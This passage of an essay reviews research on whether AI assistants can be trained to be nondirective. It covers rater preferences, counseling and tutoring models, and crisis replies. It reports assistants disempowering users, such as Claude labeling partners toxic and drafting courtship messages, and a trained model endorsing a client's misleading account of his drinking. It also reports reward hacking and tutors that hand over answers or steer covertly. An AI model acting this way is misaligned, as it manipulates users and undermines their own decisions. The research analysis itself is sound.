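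These results don't show that people are especially bad at detecting endorsement. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be from 42 to 75 percent, a range that includes the 67 percent for reframing. Individual lay raters agreed with one another less about endorsement than about anything else, but so did the trained annotators. The annotators' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for soothing and 0.40 for endorsing. The scoring guide may have contributed to the disagreement, since it describes the lowest level of one kind of endorsement as "no endorsement".

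The equal ratings are also partly reassuring, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives equal scores to replies that raters like equally, so training on such ratings would push a model neither toward the friend's manner nor away from it. The study is evidence that lay raters fail to penalize endorsement, but not that they reward it. It could have missed a preference for endorsement, since the friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations. The raters were also judging replies to strangers, and people might care more about having an ally when the quarrel is their own.

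Chi and colleagues want assistants to soothe people, endorse less, and reframe when another perspective is needed. That ideal isn't nondirective, because a reply that offers the man a kinder explanation of his friends' behavior leads him as much as one that agrees with his own explanation. A strict follower of Rogers would avoid both. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna led in most of its replies whichever persona it had, and the therapist persona made it reframe more.

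### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They cite Rogers for the idea that people must discover their values for themselves, and conclude that an assistant that substitutes its own judgments for a person's may disempower them, even if the aim is to help.

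A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. This potential is high when, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or a user regularly hands over moral judgments or personal decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on so short a scale.

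Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent for software development. In one group of severe cases, Claude called people's partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave or block them, without asking what the users valued. In another, it wrote users' messages throughout a courtship, and users seem to have sent them.

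This looks like the opposite of van Nuenen's finding that models avoid telling people to leave. The difference may arise because van Nuenen's models answered one post each, whereas these users often asked for verdicts repeatedly over dozens of exchanges. An assistant could hedge at first and give in later. The conversations were also the worst that the researchers could find among 1.5 million.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Using these ratings as a reward could therefore train an assistant to take over more decisions.

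The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or taken on judgments that weren't theirs, scored well below average. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These low ratings are the nearest thing to real evidence that approval in the moment can differ from approval later, but they are low partly because the researchers identified these cases largely by users' regret. The data also leave out people who regretted a message and never came back.

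The thumbs data have other weaknesses. Each mark applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who ask an assistant to take charge may also be easier to please. Sharma and colleagues point out that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer. The survey Cooper cites found a similar wish for a therapist who leads.

The potential for disempowerment in the rated conversations also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and the mix of users who left ratings may also have changed.

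### How much of the leading does this explain?

Chiu and colleagues suspected that models offer so many solutions because raters reward them for it. If so, raters must prefer leading replies, the reward model must learn that preference, and the assistant must change as a result. The Bradley-Terry arithmetic makes the last step plausible. But none of these studies had raters choose between advice and a reflection, so we can only guess whether they prefer advice, and by how much. The thumbs-up data come closest to such a comparison, but they come from conversations in which users had mostly asked for the kind of reply they got.

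Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also favored disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. For each conversation, they kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates imitates stronger training. The share of disempowering replies among those kept hardly changed in either direction as the number of candidates rose, although it should have grown if the reward model favored them.

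So this reward model probably wouldn't have taught Claude to take over people's decisions, but it wouldn't have corrected the habit either. The result covers only one company's reward model, tested on prompts that don't resemble ordinary use. The test also counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, though Brodley might have considered it courteous. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent and sometimes passed advice just because it came with a phrase like "but you know best", a loophole the MITI also has.

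Other stages of training could produce the same behavior. The pretraining text and the example replies used in instruction tuning may both be full of advice, and a developer that generates training data from its own written aims might reward informative replies. Another possible explanation is that many users ask what to do. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

A developer could separate the possible causes fairly easily, because it usually keeps copies of a model from different points in training. It could give the same thousand personal messages to the copies from just before and just after preference training, then count the questions, unrequested advice and words in each set of replies. If the two sets were similar, raters' preferences would be an unlikely cause. If the later copy gave much more advice, the developer could repeat the training with raters who had also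 read the next five turns of each conversation, to see how much of the increase came from judging one reply at a time.

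## Can a model be trained to follow without leading?

Programs could reflect users' statements back to them long before anyone trained a language model. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known rules imitated a Rogerian therapist. It searched each message for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a template. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here." Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because a therapist can say "tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

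ELIZA's rules also steered the conversation. The program used a ranking of keywords to choose which part of a message to take up, and when a message contained no keyword, it could return to something the person had said earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the woman moves on to her father and then types only "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. A strict coder would mark this as a change of subject. Grant and Brodley locate directiveness in the therapist's aims, so they could not call ELIZA directive, because it had no aims, or nondirective, because it neither understood the woman nor respected her.

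Some users responded to it as if it did. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Sherry Peng, writing in *The Person-Centered Journal*, had the opposite experience with a modern assistant. She gave it person-centered theory to work from, and it grasped her words and didn't judge her, but she still did not feel accepted. She kept wondering whether it said things because it had been set up to expect that she wanted to hear them. She also thought that acceptance starts to lose its meaning when it comes from something that never withholds it. Peng contrasts this with practicing empathy with a colleague, who helped her open up. Hers is one person's reflection, but it bears on Rogers's last condition, that the client must perceive the therapist's regard. If Peng's reaction is typical, better wording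 won't be enough to meet that condition.

During training, a developer can score a model's replies and their effects, but not its attitude. A model that learned to reflect back what users say because it was rewarded when this helped them grow would be nondirective only in Grant's instrumental sense. Experiments so far have aimed more modestly to get models to write the kinds of replies a good counselor or teacher would.

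### Two ways to fail a reluctant client

Motivational interviewing (MI) counselors try to "roll with resistance", which means accepting a client's arguments against changing without arguing back or dropping the subject. They can fail by confronting the client, as when they lecture a drinker about his liver, or by capitulating, as when they agree that he has no problem. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied whether training a model against one of these failures would teach it to roll with resistance or push it into the other.

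They scored replies from 0 to 3 on two scales based on the MITI.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the change, switches topic, or agrees that change is unnecessary | Argues, warns, moralizes or advises without permission |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the change | Offers generic empathy or misses what the client said |
| 2 | Keeps the change under discussion | Accurately reflects the client's position |
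| 3 | Also opens a next step for exploring it | Reflects the feeling underneath, or says the choice is the client's |

A reply that scores at least 2 on both persistence and attunement counts as rolling with resistance. High persistence with low attunement counts as confrontation, and high attunement with low persistence counts as capitulation.

The conversations came from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 counseling demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found 452 points at which a client had just voiced sustain talk, and set aside 142 for testing, all on topics that did not appear in training. For the training points, they gathered good and bad replies from therapists and models, and had a separate model score them. They then built several sets of preference pairs, which used the same good replies and differed only in the kind of bad reply paired with them. In one set the bad replies capitulated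 to the client, in another they confronted the client, and other sets mixed the two.

They trained with DPO, which minimizes this quantity for each pair:

- loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(good) ÷ π₀(good)) − ln(π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ is the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to the frozen copy. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is initially zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used.

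The loss falls just as far if the good reply stays as likely as before and the bad one drops to a quarter of its old probability. So the model can learn the preference without changing its behavior. If a model already almost never shames a drinker, users won't notice when the shaming reply becomes even rarer. When Chen and colleagues used only failures that another model had written on request as the bad replies, the trained model ranked about 80 percent of the training pairs correctly but wrote much the same replies as before. Its replies changed only after they added failures they had sampled from the model itself before training.

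This explanation is plausible, and Chen and colleagues cite other research that supports it, but their own evidence is weaker than it looks. In one part of their appendix, they blame the same unsuccessful trial on too small an update. They also tripled the number of passes through the data and doubled the learning rate before the later runs, and either change could explain the different result.

### What the training changed

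The three models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before training, all three confronted clients much more often than they capitulated. Another model measured the effect of penalizing confrontation by comparing each trained model's replies with those of its untrained version on the 142 test points, without labels showing which was which. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.50 means no difference.

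| Model | Confronted before training | Capitulated before training | Goal persistence, win rate after | Attunement, win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

All three models became less persistent in each of their three training runs. Qwen3 and Llama also became more attuned, but Qwen2.5, which had confronted clients most, showed no measurable improvement in attunement. The trade-off grew when training held the models less tightly to their starting points. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, Qwen3's win rate fell to 0.26 for persistence and rose to 0.73 for attunement.

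Penalizing capitulation had almost no effect. On Qwen3, both win rates stayed within 0.03 of even. Chen and colleagues explain that the models capitulated so rarely that there was little to correct. The other two models had only 20 and 47 training pairs, too few to show that the penalty can't work. Llama became slightly less persistent, though the penalty should have made it more persistent.

These changes are in which of two replies a judge prefers, and they can be real but small. On the scale from 0 to 3, Qwen3 averaged 2.92 for persistence both before and after training, while its attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. It also confronted clients less often in the test than in the table, because the test used its single most likely reply, while the table's shares come from more varied samples. About 85 percent of its test replies already rolled with resistance before training.

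One sentence in Qwen3's instructions improved attunement more than training did. It told the model to accept the client's reluctance, show that it understood their view and respect their right to choose, without losing sight of the session's purpose. With this sentence, the untrained model had a win rate of 0.81 for attunement and 0.45 for persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent, and that the optimization causes the loss of persistence. The first conclusion is reasonable, since 0.45 isn't clearly below an even 0.50. The second is less secure, because 0.45 isn't clearly above the trained model's 0.40.

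Training Qwen3 only to imitate the good replies, with no rejected replies, lowered its win rate for persistence to 0.35 and hardly changed its attunement. So a model can lose persistence even when it isn't penalized for confronting. The good replies may have been gentler about the goal than what Qwen3 would have written.

For a developer who only wants a more attuned counselor, the easiest option is the one-sentence instruction. Baldo and colleagues also changed models' manner without training, by offering each kind of reply as a tool. But an instruction has to keep working throughout a long conversation, and Chen and colleagues tested only single replies. They also didn't test the instruction on the other two models.

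### Trained coders disagreed about persistence

Because the results depend heavily on who judges the replies, Chen and colleagues had three coders with two years of counseling training score 96 of them. Agreement between pairs of coders, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for goal persistence. One coder gave high persistence scores to assertive replies that pushed the agenda, while the other two didn't. Between those two, agreement on persistence was 0.65.

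Two automatic judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.73 for persistence, only after Chen and colleagues rewrote the instructions. The new instructions allowed a judge to give a score of 2 or more only if it quoted the words that kept the change under discussion. Requiring a quotation is a useful way to make a vague criterion checkable, but it doesn't show that the criterion is right. In direct comparisons between two replies, the majority of human coders agreed with the judge in 76 percent of decided cases for persistence and 71 percent for attunement.

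The scores of real therapists also suggest that, even within MI, a counselor who persists more isn't necessarily a better one. Experts had already labeled the AnnoMI sessions as high or low in quality. Attunement was much higher in the high-quality sessions, averaging 1.56 compared with 0.49 in the low-quality ones. Persistence was slightly lower, at 1.66 compared with 1.95.

### When is losing persistence a loss?

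A strict follower of Rogers would not want goal persistence. If a client who came to discuss her drinking brings up a fight with her sister, accurately reflecting what she says about the fight scores 0 for persistence and counts as capitulation.

Chen and colleagues defend persistence because an MI client chose the goal, and they don't assume that their findings apply when someone else imposes it. This defense is fair when a client came to a counselor for help with drinking, but in the experiment a model inferred each client's goal from the first six turns of the transcript. The defense doesn't apply to most people who tell an assistant about their lives, because they haven't agreed to any goal.

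Whether the training did any harm therefore depends on what replaced the persistence. Two of Chen and colleagues' examples show the difference. In the first, a client thinks his habits are normal for a university student. Before the training, Qwen3's reply is a question about whether he has thought about the effect on his health, relationships or schoolwork. After the training, its reply is that it's okay if he isn't concerned, and that it's good they are talking about it. A Rogerian might find "that's okay" too close to approval, but would probably prefer it to the question, which lists three things the client ought to worry about.

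In the second example, a client explains that he doesn't drink many beers in a row but has five or six over the evening. The untrained model replies that this can still be binge drinking. The trained model tells him he has a good point and that what matters is how the drinking happens rather than the total. Any MI counselor would count this reply as a failure, and so should a Rogerian. The model endorsed the client's account instead of showing that it understood it, and the reply is misleading about alcohol. A reflection such as "Spread over an evening, it doesn't feel like much to you" would have followed him without taking his side.

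The goal persistence scale gives 0 both to a counselor who follows the client to a new topic and to one who assures him that his drinking is fine, so it can't separate the two. Counts of set phrases suggest that Qwen3's decline came mostly from pushing less. The share of its replies containing phrases like "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31 to 22 percent, while the share with phrases like "that's okay" or "you're right" rose only from 10 to 11 percent. Llama changed differently. The share of its replies with phrases typical of reflections rose from 54 to 66 percent. These counts are crude, since a model can agree with someone in many ways that aren't on a list. But if they are roughly right, a good part of what Chen and colleagues report as a drawback would be an improvement for a developer who wanted nondirectiveness.

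Such a developer would need to label endorsement separately and penalize it along with pushing. Chen and colleagues also recommend training against both of their failures at once. Their own even mix of the two still showed a tradeoff, with win rates of 0.42 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement, but there were so few examples of real capitulation that this was not a strong test.

### Scoring replies for autonomy

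A more direct approach is to include respect for the client in the criteria for preference judgments. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) did this in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, with the help of professors of social work and psychiatry. They collected replies to 26,483 messages from people seeking help, using four models from a pool of 20 for each message. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Four were empathy, relevance, clarity and safety, and the other three were whether the reply encouraged self-exploration, supported the client's autonomy and confidence, and suited the client's readiness to change. The resulting dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, contains about 36,000 preference pairs. Two psychotherapists judged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the labels on 184 and 170 of them, respectively.

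Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on the pairs. They then had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write eight replies to each message and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. They trained the Llama model on that pair with DPO and repeated the process. GPT-4o, judging by the same criteria, preferred the trained model's replies to its own 87 percent of the time, or 77 percent when the replies were of similar length. The therapists agreed with most of these judgments. When length was unrestricted, they preferred the trained model for self-exploration in every case and for autonomy in 94 percent. The trained model lost to GPT-4o mainly on clarity, where the therapists preferred GPT-4o 80 percent of the time because the trained model's replies were so long. When the lengths were similar, they preferred the trained model for clarity too.

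Raters can recognize something they call support for autonomy, and training can produce more of it, but the winning replies weren't nondirective. In one example, a client says she spent a winter fearing that people were trying to poison her, and she suspects that something more than anxiety is wrong. The trained model acknowledges her distress at length and asks about her other symptoms. It then proposes looking for patterns and triggers and developing grounding techniques, which sets most of an agenda before she has said anything more. Zhang and colleagues praise the reply for promoting self-exploration, and a worried client might well welcome it.

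The criteria partly explain this. Encouraging someone to reflect on their feelings is process direction, and judging how ready a client is to change assumes that there is something to change. The way Zhang and colleagues built the pairs also limited what a model could learn about autonomy. They averaged each reply's seven scores and kept a pair for training only if the averages differed by at least 1 point, or 7 points in total. Two replies can differ by at most 4 points on any one criterion, so every preferred reply scored higher on at least two criteria, and no pair differed only in how well the replies respected the client's autonomy. The model therefore learned to write replies that GPT-4o rated better overall.

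A developer who cared about steering could keep only the pairs this rule removes. There would be fewer of them, and raters would find them harder to judge.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when they trained only on the original pairs, the win rate rose and then fell. They associate this pattern with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal. Training on the model's own new replies was steadier, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model learns more from its own failures than from others'.

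### Rewards that teach a formula

A much smaller experiment came close to recreating ELIZA. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, on scenes from the television series *In Treatment*. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that summed scores for fluency, suitable emotional tone, relevance to what the client said, empathy and positive sentiment.

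The trained model labeled the therapist's emotion correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the original GPT-2, though most of the therapists' lines were neutral and the model tended to default to neutral. On a scale from 1 to 5, its relevance rose from 1.74 after ordinary fine-tuning to 1.83 after reinforcement learning, while its practical helpfulness rose only from 1.48 to 1.49. The researchers found that many of its replies were questions. It asked someone having flashbacks after an accident, "Do you want to talk about it?" When someone didn't know how to respond to an ex's texts, it sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?"

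Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight. They measured it by how similar in meaning a reply was to the client's message, and repeating the message is the surest way to score well on that measure. A current model would phrase its repetitions better, but the same reward would still favor them. Rogers's imitators also ended up repeating what clients said, because they copied the most visible part of what he did.

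Other researchers have tried to stop models from overusing certain strategies. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two collections of conversations in which each supportive reply is labeled with its strategy, from a set of 8 in one collection and 16 in the other. They sampled several replies to each situation and checked how often the model chose the same strategy as the supporter in the data. If at least one reply matched, they rewarded the model for both accuracy and consistency. If none matched, they rewarded it for varying its strategies.

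On the first collection, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a bias score of 1.12, compared with 1.73 after reinforcement learning with a standard reward. Its accuracy was about the same on one measure and slightly better on another. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved on both bias and accuracy. Human raters who compared 50 replies preferred the new method's about 40 percent of the time and the standard method's about 26 percent, and called the rest ties.

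The models did not necessarily lead less as a result. They were rewarded for choosing the strategy that the supporter in the data had used, and the supporters in the first collection were crowdworkers. If a crowdworker made a suggestion, the model was rewarded for making one too. Zhou and colleagues report how lopsided the models' choices were but not which strategies they favored, so correcting the imbalance could have made the models more directive or less. The method could still help a developer who had conversations by skilled person-centered therapists, because it would teach a model to match their mix of replies.

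### Looking ahead in the conversation

Scoring one reply at a time can favor advice over a reflection that would have brought out more later, so some researchers reward a reply for what follows it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this for writing, programming and mathematics. After the assistant wrote a reply, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply was the average score of these possible futures:

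- score = success at the user's task − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity

A trained assistant based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did about 18 percent better at the tasks than the best untrained alternative and about 46 percent better on interactivity. It also used fewer words. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

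The training made the assistant lead more. It learned to ask what tone a writer wanted and to suggest adding anecdotes. Wu and colleagues criticize ordinary assistants for passively following requests. Someone writing an article would probably welcome the change, but it shows that looking further ahead doesn't by itself favor following. A longer horizon lets training reward a reflection for what the user goes on to say, but it equally rewards a clever question that gets the user to the goal sooner.

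The simulated user in these experiments always had a goal, and the score depended on reaching it. In the writing task, the goal was to reproduce an existing article. When a woman is wondering whether to quit her job, there is no existing answer to score her decision against, so a developer would have to choose what counts as a good outcome. If the simulated user secretly wanted to quit, the assistant would learn to help people quit.

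Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, applied a similar idea to emotional support. A program tried different sequences of strategies with a simulated person in distress, scored the replies that followed, and used those scores to rate the earlier choices. The trained model chose the same strategy as the human supporter 65 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for Claude 3.5. The score for replies combined empathy, information, naturalness and the effectiveness of the strategy, with effectiveness counting double. It did not reward leaving a topic or a decision to the user, so a model that gently steered people toward feeling better would have scored well.

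### Tutors that withhold the answer

Researchers who train AI tutors have the most experience in stopping a model from saying what it knows. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a seven-billion-parameter model tutor a simulated student in mathematics. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was:

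- reward = share of attempts the student got right − λ, if a judge found that the tutor gave the answer away or was otherwise a poor teacher

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's success, percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

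Rewarding the tutor only for the student's success taught it to give the answer nearly every time. The penalty largely stopped this, but the student also succeeded less often. The student's success was poor evidence of learning anyway, because it could still see the tutor's words during the test and copy the answer.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, removed that advantage. Their student took the test on a similar problem with different numbers or a different story, and could see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor could therefore improve the result only by getting the student to write down reasoning that it could use again. They measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

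- gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

A student who went from 40 percent to 70 percent would have a gain of 0.5. Although giving answers no longer helped, the trained tutor still gave the solution away in 61 percent of conversations when there was no rule against it, and the student learned just as much. Macina and colleagues explain that training doesn't remove a behavior that doesn't lower the reward. They therefore gave the tutor a fixed penalty if it said anything false or handed over the solution, however much the student had learned.

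With these conditions, the same training method worked on models from 4 to 27 billion parameters. An automatic scorer rated the largest tutor's replies above those of human teachers 89 percent of the time, up from 82 percent before training. The tutors also asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before training, though they weren't explicitly rewarded for it.

Rewarding good outcomes probably won't remove a model's habit of advising people if the advice does no measurable harm, so a developer would have to forbid the advice outright. A narrow rule looks feasible, since a judge can check whether an assistant told someone to leave her boyfriend about as easily as whether a tutor gave a student the answer.

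But a tutor that never states the answer may still lead the student to it by choosing hints that bring the student closer to a solution the tutor has worked out. In mathematics, that is good teaching. An assistant trained in the same way on personal decisions would learn to lead people to a conclusion without stating it, which is harder to notice than advice and which Grant and Brodley would like even less. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) partly addresses this by including in its definition of a leak hints that narrow the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step. It also treats the same worked solution as a leak in one lesson and as appropriate in another where the tutor is authorized to give it. Brodley made a similar distinction when she let therapists give advice that a client had asked for.

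A developer could borrow the hidden-words test for decisions that have no right answer. After a conversation about quitting, a real or simulated user would write down the reasons for and against, and the assistant would lose points for each reason it had mentioned first. Rahman and colleagues measured something similar when they compared people's advice with what their own chatbot had written. An assistant that said nothing would get a perfect score, so the developer would also have to reward it for understanding the user.

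Good teachers gradually withdraw support, for instance by giving students work to do alone. Macina and colleagues also found that their tutors stopped doing this, because the benefit comes after the conversation ends and the reward didn't cover that period. An assistant trained on one conversation at a time would likewise get no reward for suggesting that the user take a few days to think without its help.

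## What would a nondirectiveness objective conflict with?

A developer who trained an assistant to be less directive would still want it to answer questions, supply facts and respond to emergencies. These aims conflict with nondirectiveness less often than one might expect, because nondirective therapists do several things that a crude training rule would forbid. When they do conflict, the developer has to decide which to prioritize.

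### "Just tell me"

Suppose a woman spends twenty minutes telling an assistant about her job and then writes, "Just tell me what you'd do." The assistant replies that she seems to want someone else to make the decision.

This sounds like something Rogers might have said, but Brodley would have disapproved, because she wanted therapists to answer clients' questions and give explanations when asked.

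Such requests can lead a client-centered therapist to interpret and advise. Witty describes a client called Lourdes, who had left her widowed mother in Honduras and still suffered from the contempt her mother had shown her since puberty. When Lourdes asked for help understanding that contempt, she and Witty pieced together a tentative explanation from religious views of women, attitudes in Latin America and the mother's own unhappy relationships with men. Lourdes also had Witty comment on letters to her mother and help her prepare for their phone calls. Rogers's 1946 list of things to avoid included both interpretation and advice, but Witty presents this work as client-centered therapy because Lourdes set the tasks.

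Doctors face the same request. *‘It’s a nightmare’*, an interview study of German and Swiss specialists who offer to sequence a sick child's genome, reports that parents frequently ask them, "What would you do?" Some never answer. Others answer if the parents seem very helpless, or describe what other parents have chosen. In *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, by Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024), one doctor tells parents what he or she would probably do, but adds that it may not be best for them and admits never having been in their position. The doctor remarks that this takes five minutes that nobody pays for. Another volunteers an opinion at once, reasoning that most parents will infer one anyway.

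Refusing to answer doesn't reliably prevent steering either. In Psychotherapy Networker's *I Just Want Your Advice!*, the therapist Lynn Grodzki describes asking a client whether she could find a productive way forward and whether there were new goals to set at work, and counts these questions as advice.

So this conflict arises when a user wants a verdict on a personal decision and the company forbids the assistant to give one, as OpenAI's 2025 guidelines did for a breakup. It is mostly not a conflict between nondirectiveness and helpfulness. An assistant that has heard only one side of a story can often truthfully say that it doesn't know enough to give a verdict, and Brodley would accept that reason. The reason is less convincing after the user has spent twenty minutes describing their savings, their manager and a job offer.

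A company could also withhold verdicts because an assistant with millions of users might push them all the same way. The company could give this reason openly, without suggesting that the woman is unfit to hear an opinion. But she would still go without the answer she asked for.

### A fact the user doesn't have

The woman now writes that she'll resign on Friday. She mentioned earlier that her company pays its annual bonus to everyone still employed on the 30th, which is the following week. If the assistant replies only that she sounds relieved to have settled it, that may be accurate, but she may lose the bonus because the assistant didn't mention the date.

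Rogers's 1946 list doesn't include giving information, though some later researchers counted giving information as leading. Genetic counselors, who help people understand inherited diseases and decide whether to be tested for them, have the most experience with this problem. Eichinger and colleagues trace the profession's rule of nondirectiveness to the United States at the end of the 1960s. Counselors wanted to protect patients' choices and to separate themselves from paternalistic medicine and from eugenics, the earlier campaigns to control who had children. The women's rights movement also contributed.

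Genetic counselors never took the rule to mean that they should withhold facts. The US National Society of Genetic Counselors' *Code of Ethics*, last revised in 2017, commits members to giving clients the necessary facts and clarifying the alternatives and their likely consequences, "free of coercion", though it doesn't use the word *nondirective*.

In practice, genetic counselors gave more than facts. Susan Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, coded transcripts of 131 consultations and found an average of 5.8 pieces of advice and 5.8 evaluative remarks per consultation. These averages don't show how much of the advice concerned the decision itself, which matters because advising a patient to bring a relative to the next appointment intrudes much less than advising her to end a pregnancy.

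Since then the norm has weakened where a test result can lead to treatment. In NSGC Perspectives' *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, the genetic counselor and bioethicist Leila Jamal argues that counselors should recommend a course when the evidence clearly favors it, with the patient free to decline. Jamal gives the example of cancer genetics, where patients receive overwhelming amounts of data. Some of the doctors in Eichinger and colleagues' study also felt that nondirectiveness had lost importance as genetic findings became more useful for treatment, and some newer guidelines omit the term.

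The norm of nondirectiveness survives where medicine has little to offer, as in predictive testing for Huntington's disease. The disease is incurable, and the child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. In *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026) observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk, held in Wales and southern England between 2018 and 2020. The counselors called their approach nondirective, but they used it to question people closely about whether they wanted the result and could live with it. One patient, Susan, had lost her mother the previous year. A clinician wrote to her raising the possibility of delaying the test, and at the next appointment asked whether she would want to think about that "or not".

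That is a good model for the bonus. The assistant can mention the date once and let her decide whether to discuss it. A strict coder would object because the assistant chose the topic, but she brought up the bonus herself and would have good reason to be angry if the assistant had kept quiet. The clinic's questions put more pressure on Susan, because she can't get the test without satisfying the people who ask them. Doheny and colleagues warn that such counseling can get in the way of a patient's own decision.

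Facts steer more when the helper chooses them to favor one side. Telling the woman that many people regret resigning without another offer, but not how many are glad they did, would in effect advise her against it. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* warns that framing can also steer patients unintentionally. A one in four chance that a child will be ill is also a three in four chance that the child won't be, and couples may respond differently to the two versions. One geneticist in Eichinger and colleagues' study says that a test "is offered" rather than "is indicated", because patients hear "indicated" as an order. Counselors can't remove this influence entirely, but they can state a risk both ways.

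### Danger

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his family would manage better without him and that he has been putting his papers in order. The assistant replies that he feels like a burden to them. He may well feel understood, but the assistant has neither asked whether he is thinking of killing himself nor told him where to get help.

According to Witty, Rogers thought that in emergencies therapists should deepen their acceptance and empathy instead of turning to a technique. Samaritans, a large British suicide-prevention helpline, works on a similar principle. Its volunteers listen without judging or directing, according to *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*.

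The evidence on crisis lines is encouraging but doesn't settle whether volunteers should direct callers. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of telephone services, including one on Samaritans, and callers' suicidal distress fell in all nine. Several studies measured callers before and after the conversation, so some might have calmed down anyway. The review also doesn't compare following callers' lead with directing them.

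The man also differs from a Samaritans caller because he has told a general-purpose program, while the caller has already reached a service with trained people. Developers ask their assistants to point people in his position toward help. Giving him a number to call adds an option he may not have considered, and the assistant can still listen closely. Asking him directly about suicide breaks Rogers's rule against questioning, but I don't see how respecting his right to run his own life requires avoiding the question.

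How an assistant responds to people at risk depends on whose replies it is trained to copy. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had a second model rate replies to 64 online posts from people who might be at risk. Before training on popular human replies from online forums, the assistant recognized the risk in 77 percent of the posts and pointed to support in 59 percent. Afterward, those figures fell to 31 and 20 percent, and the share of its replies that could cause harm rose from 3 to 27 percent. A developer who trained an assistant on transcripts of good listeners would need to check for similar losses, especially if nobody in the transcripts was in danger.

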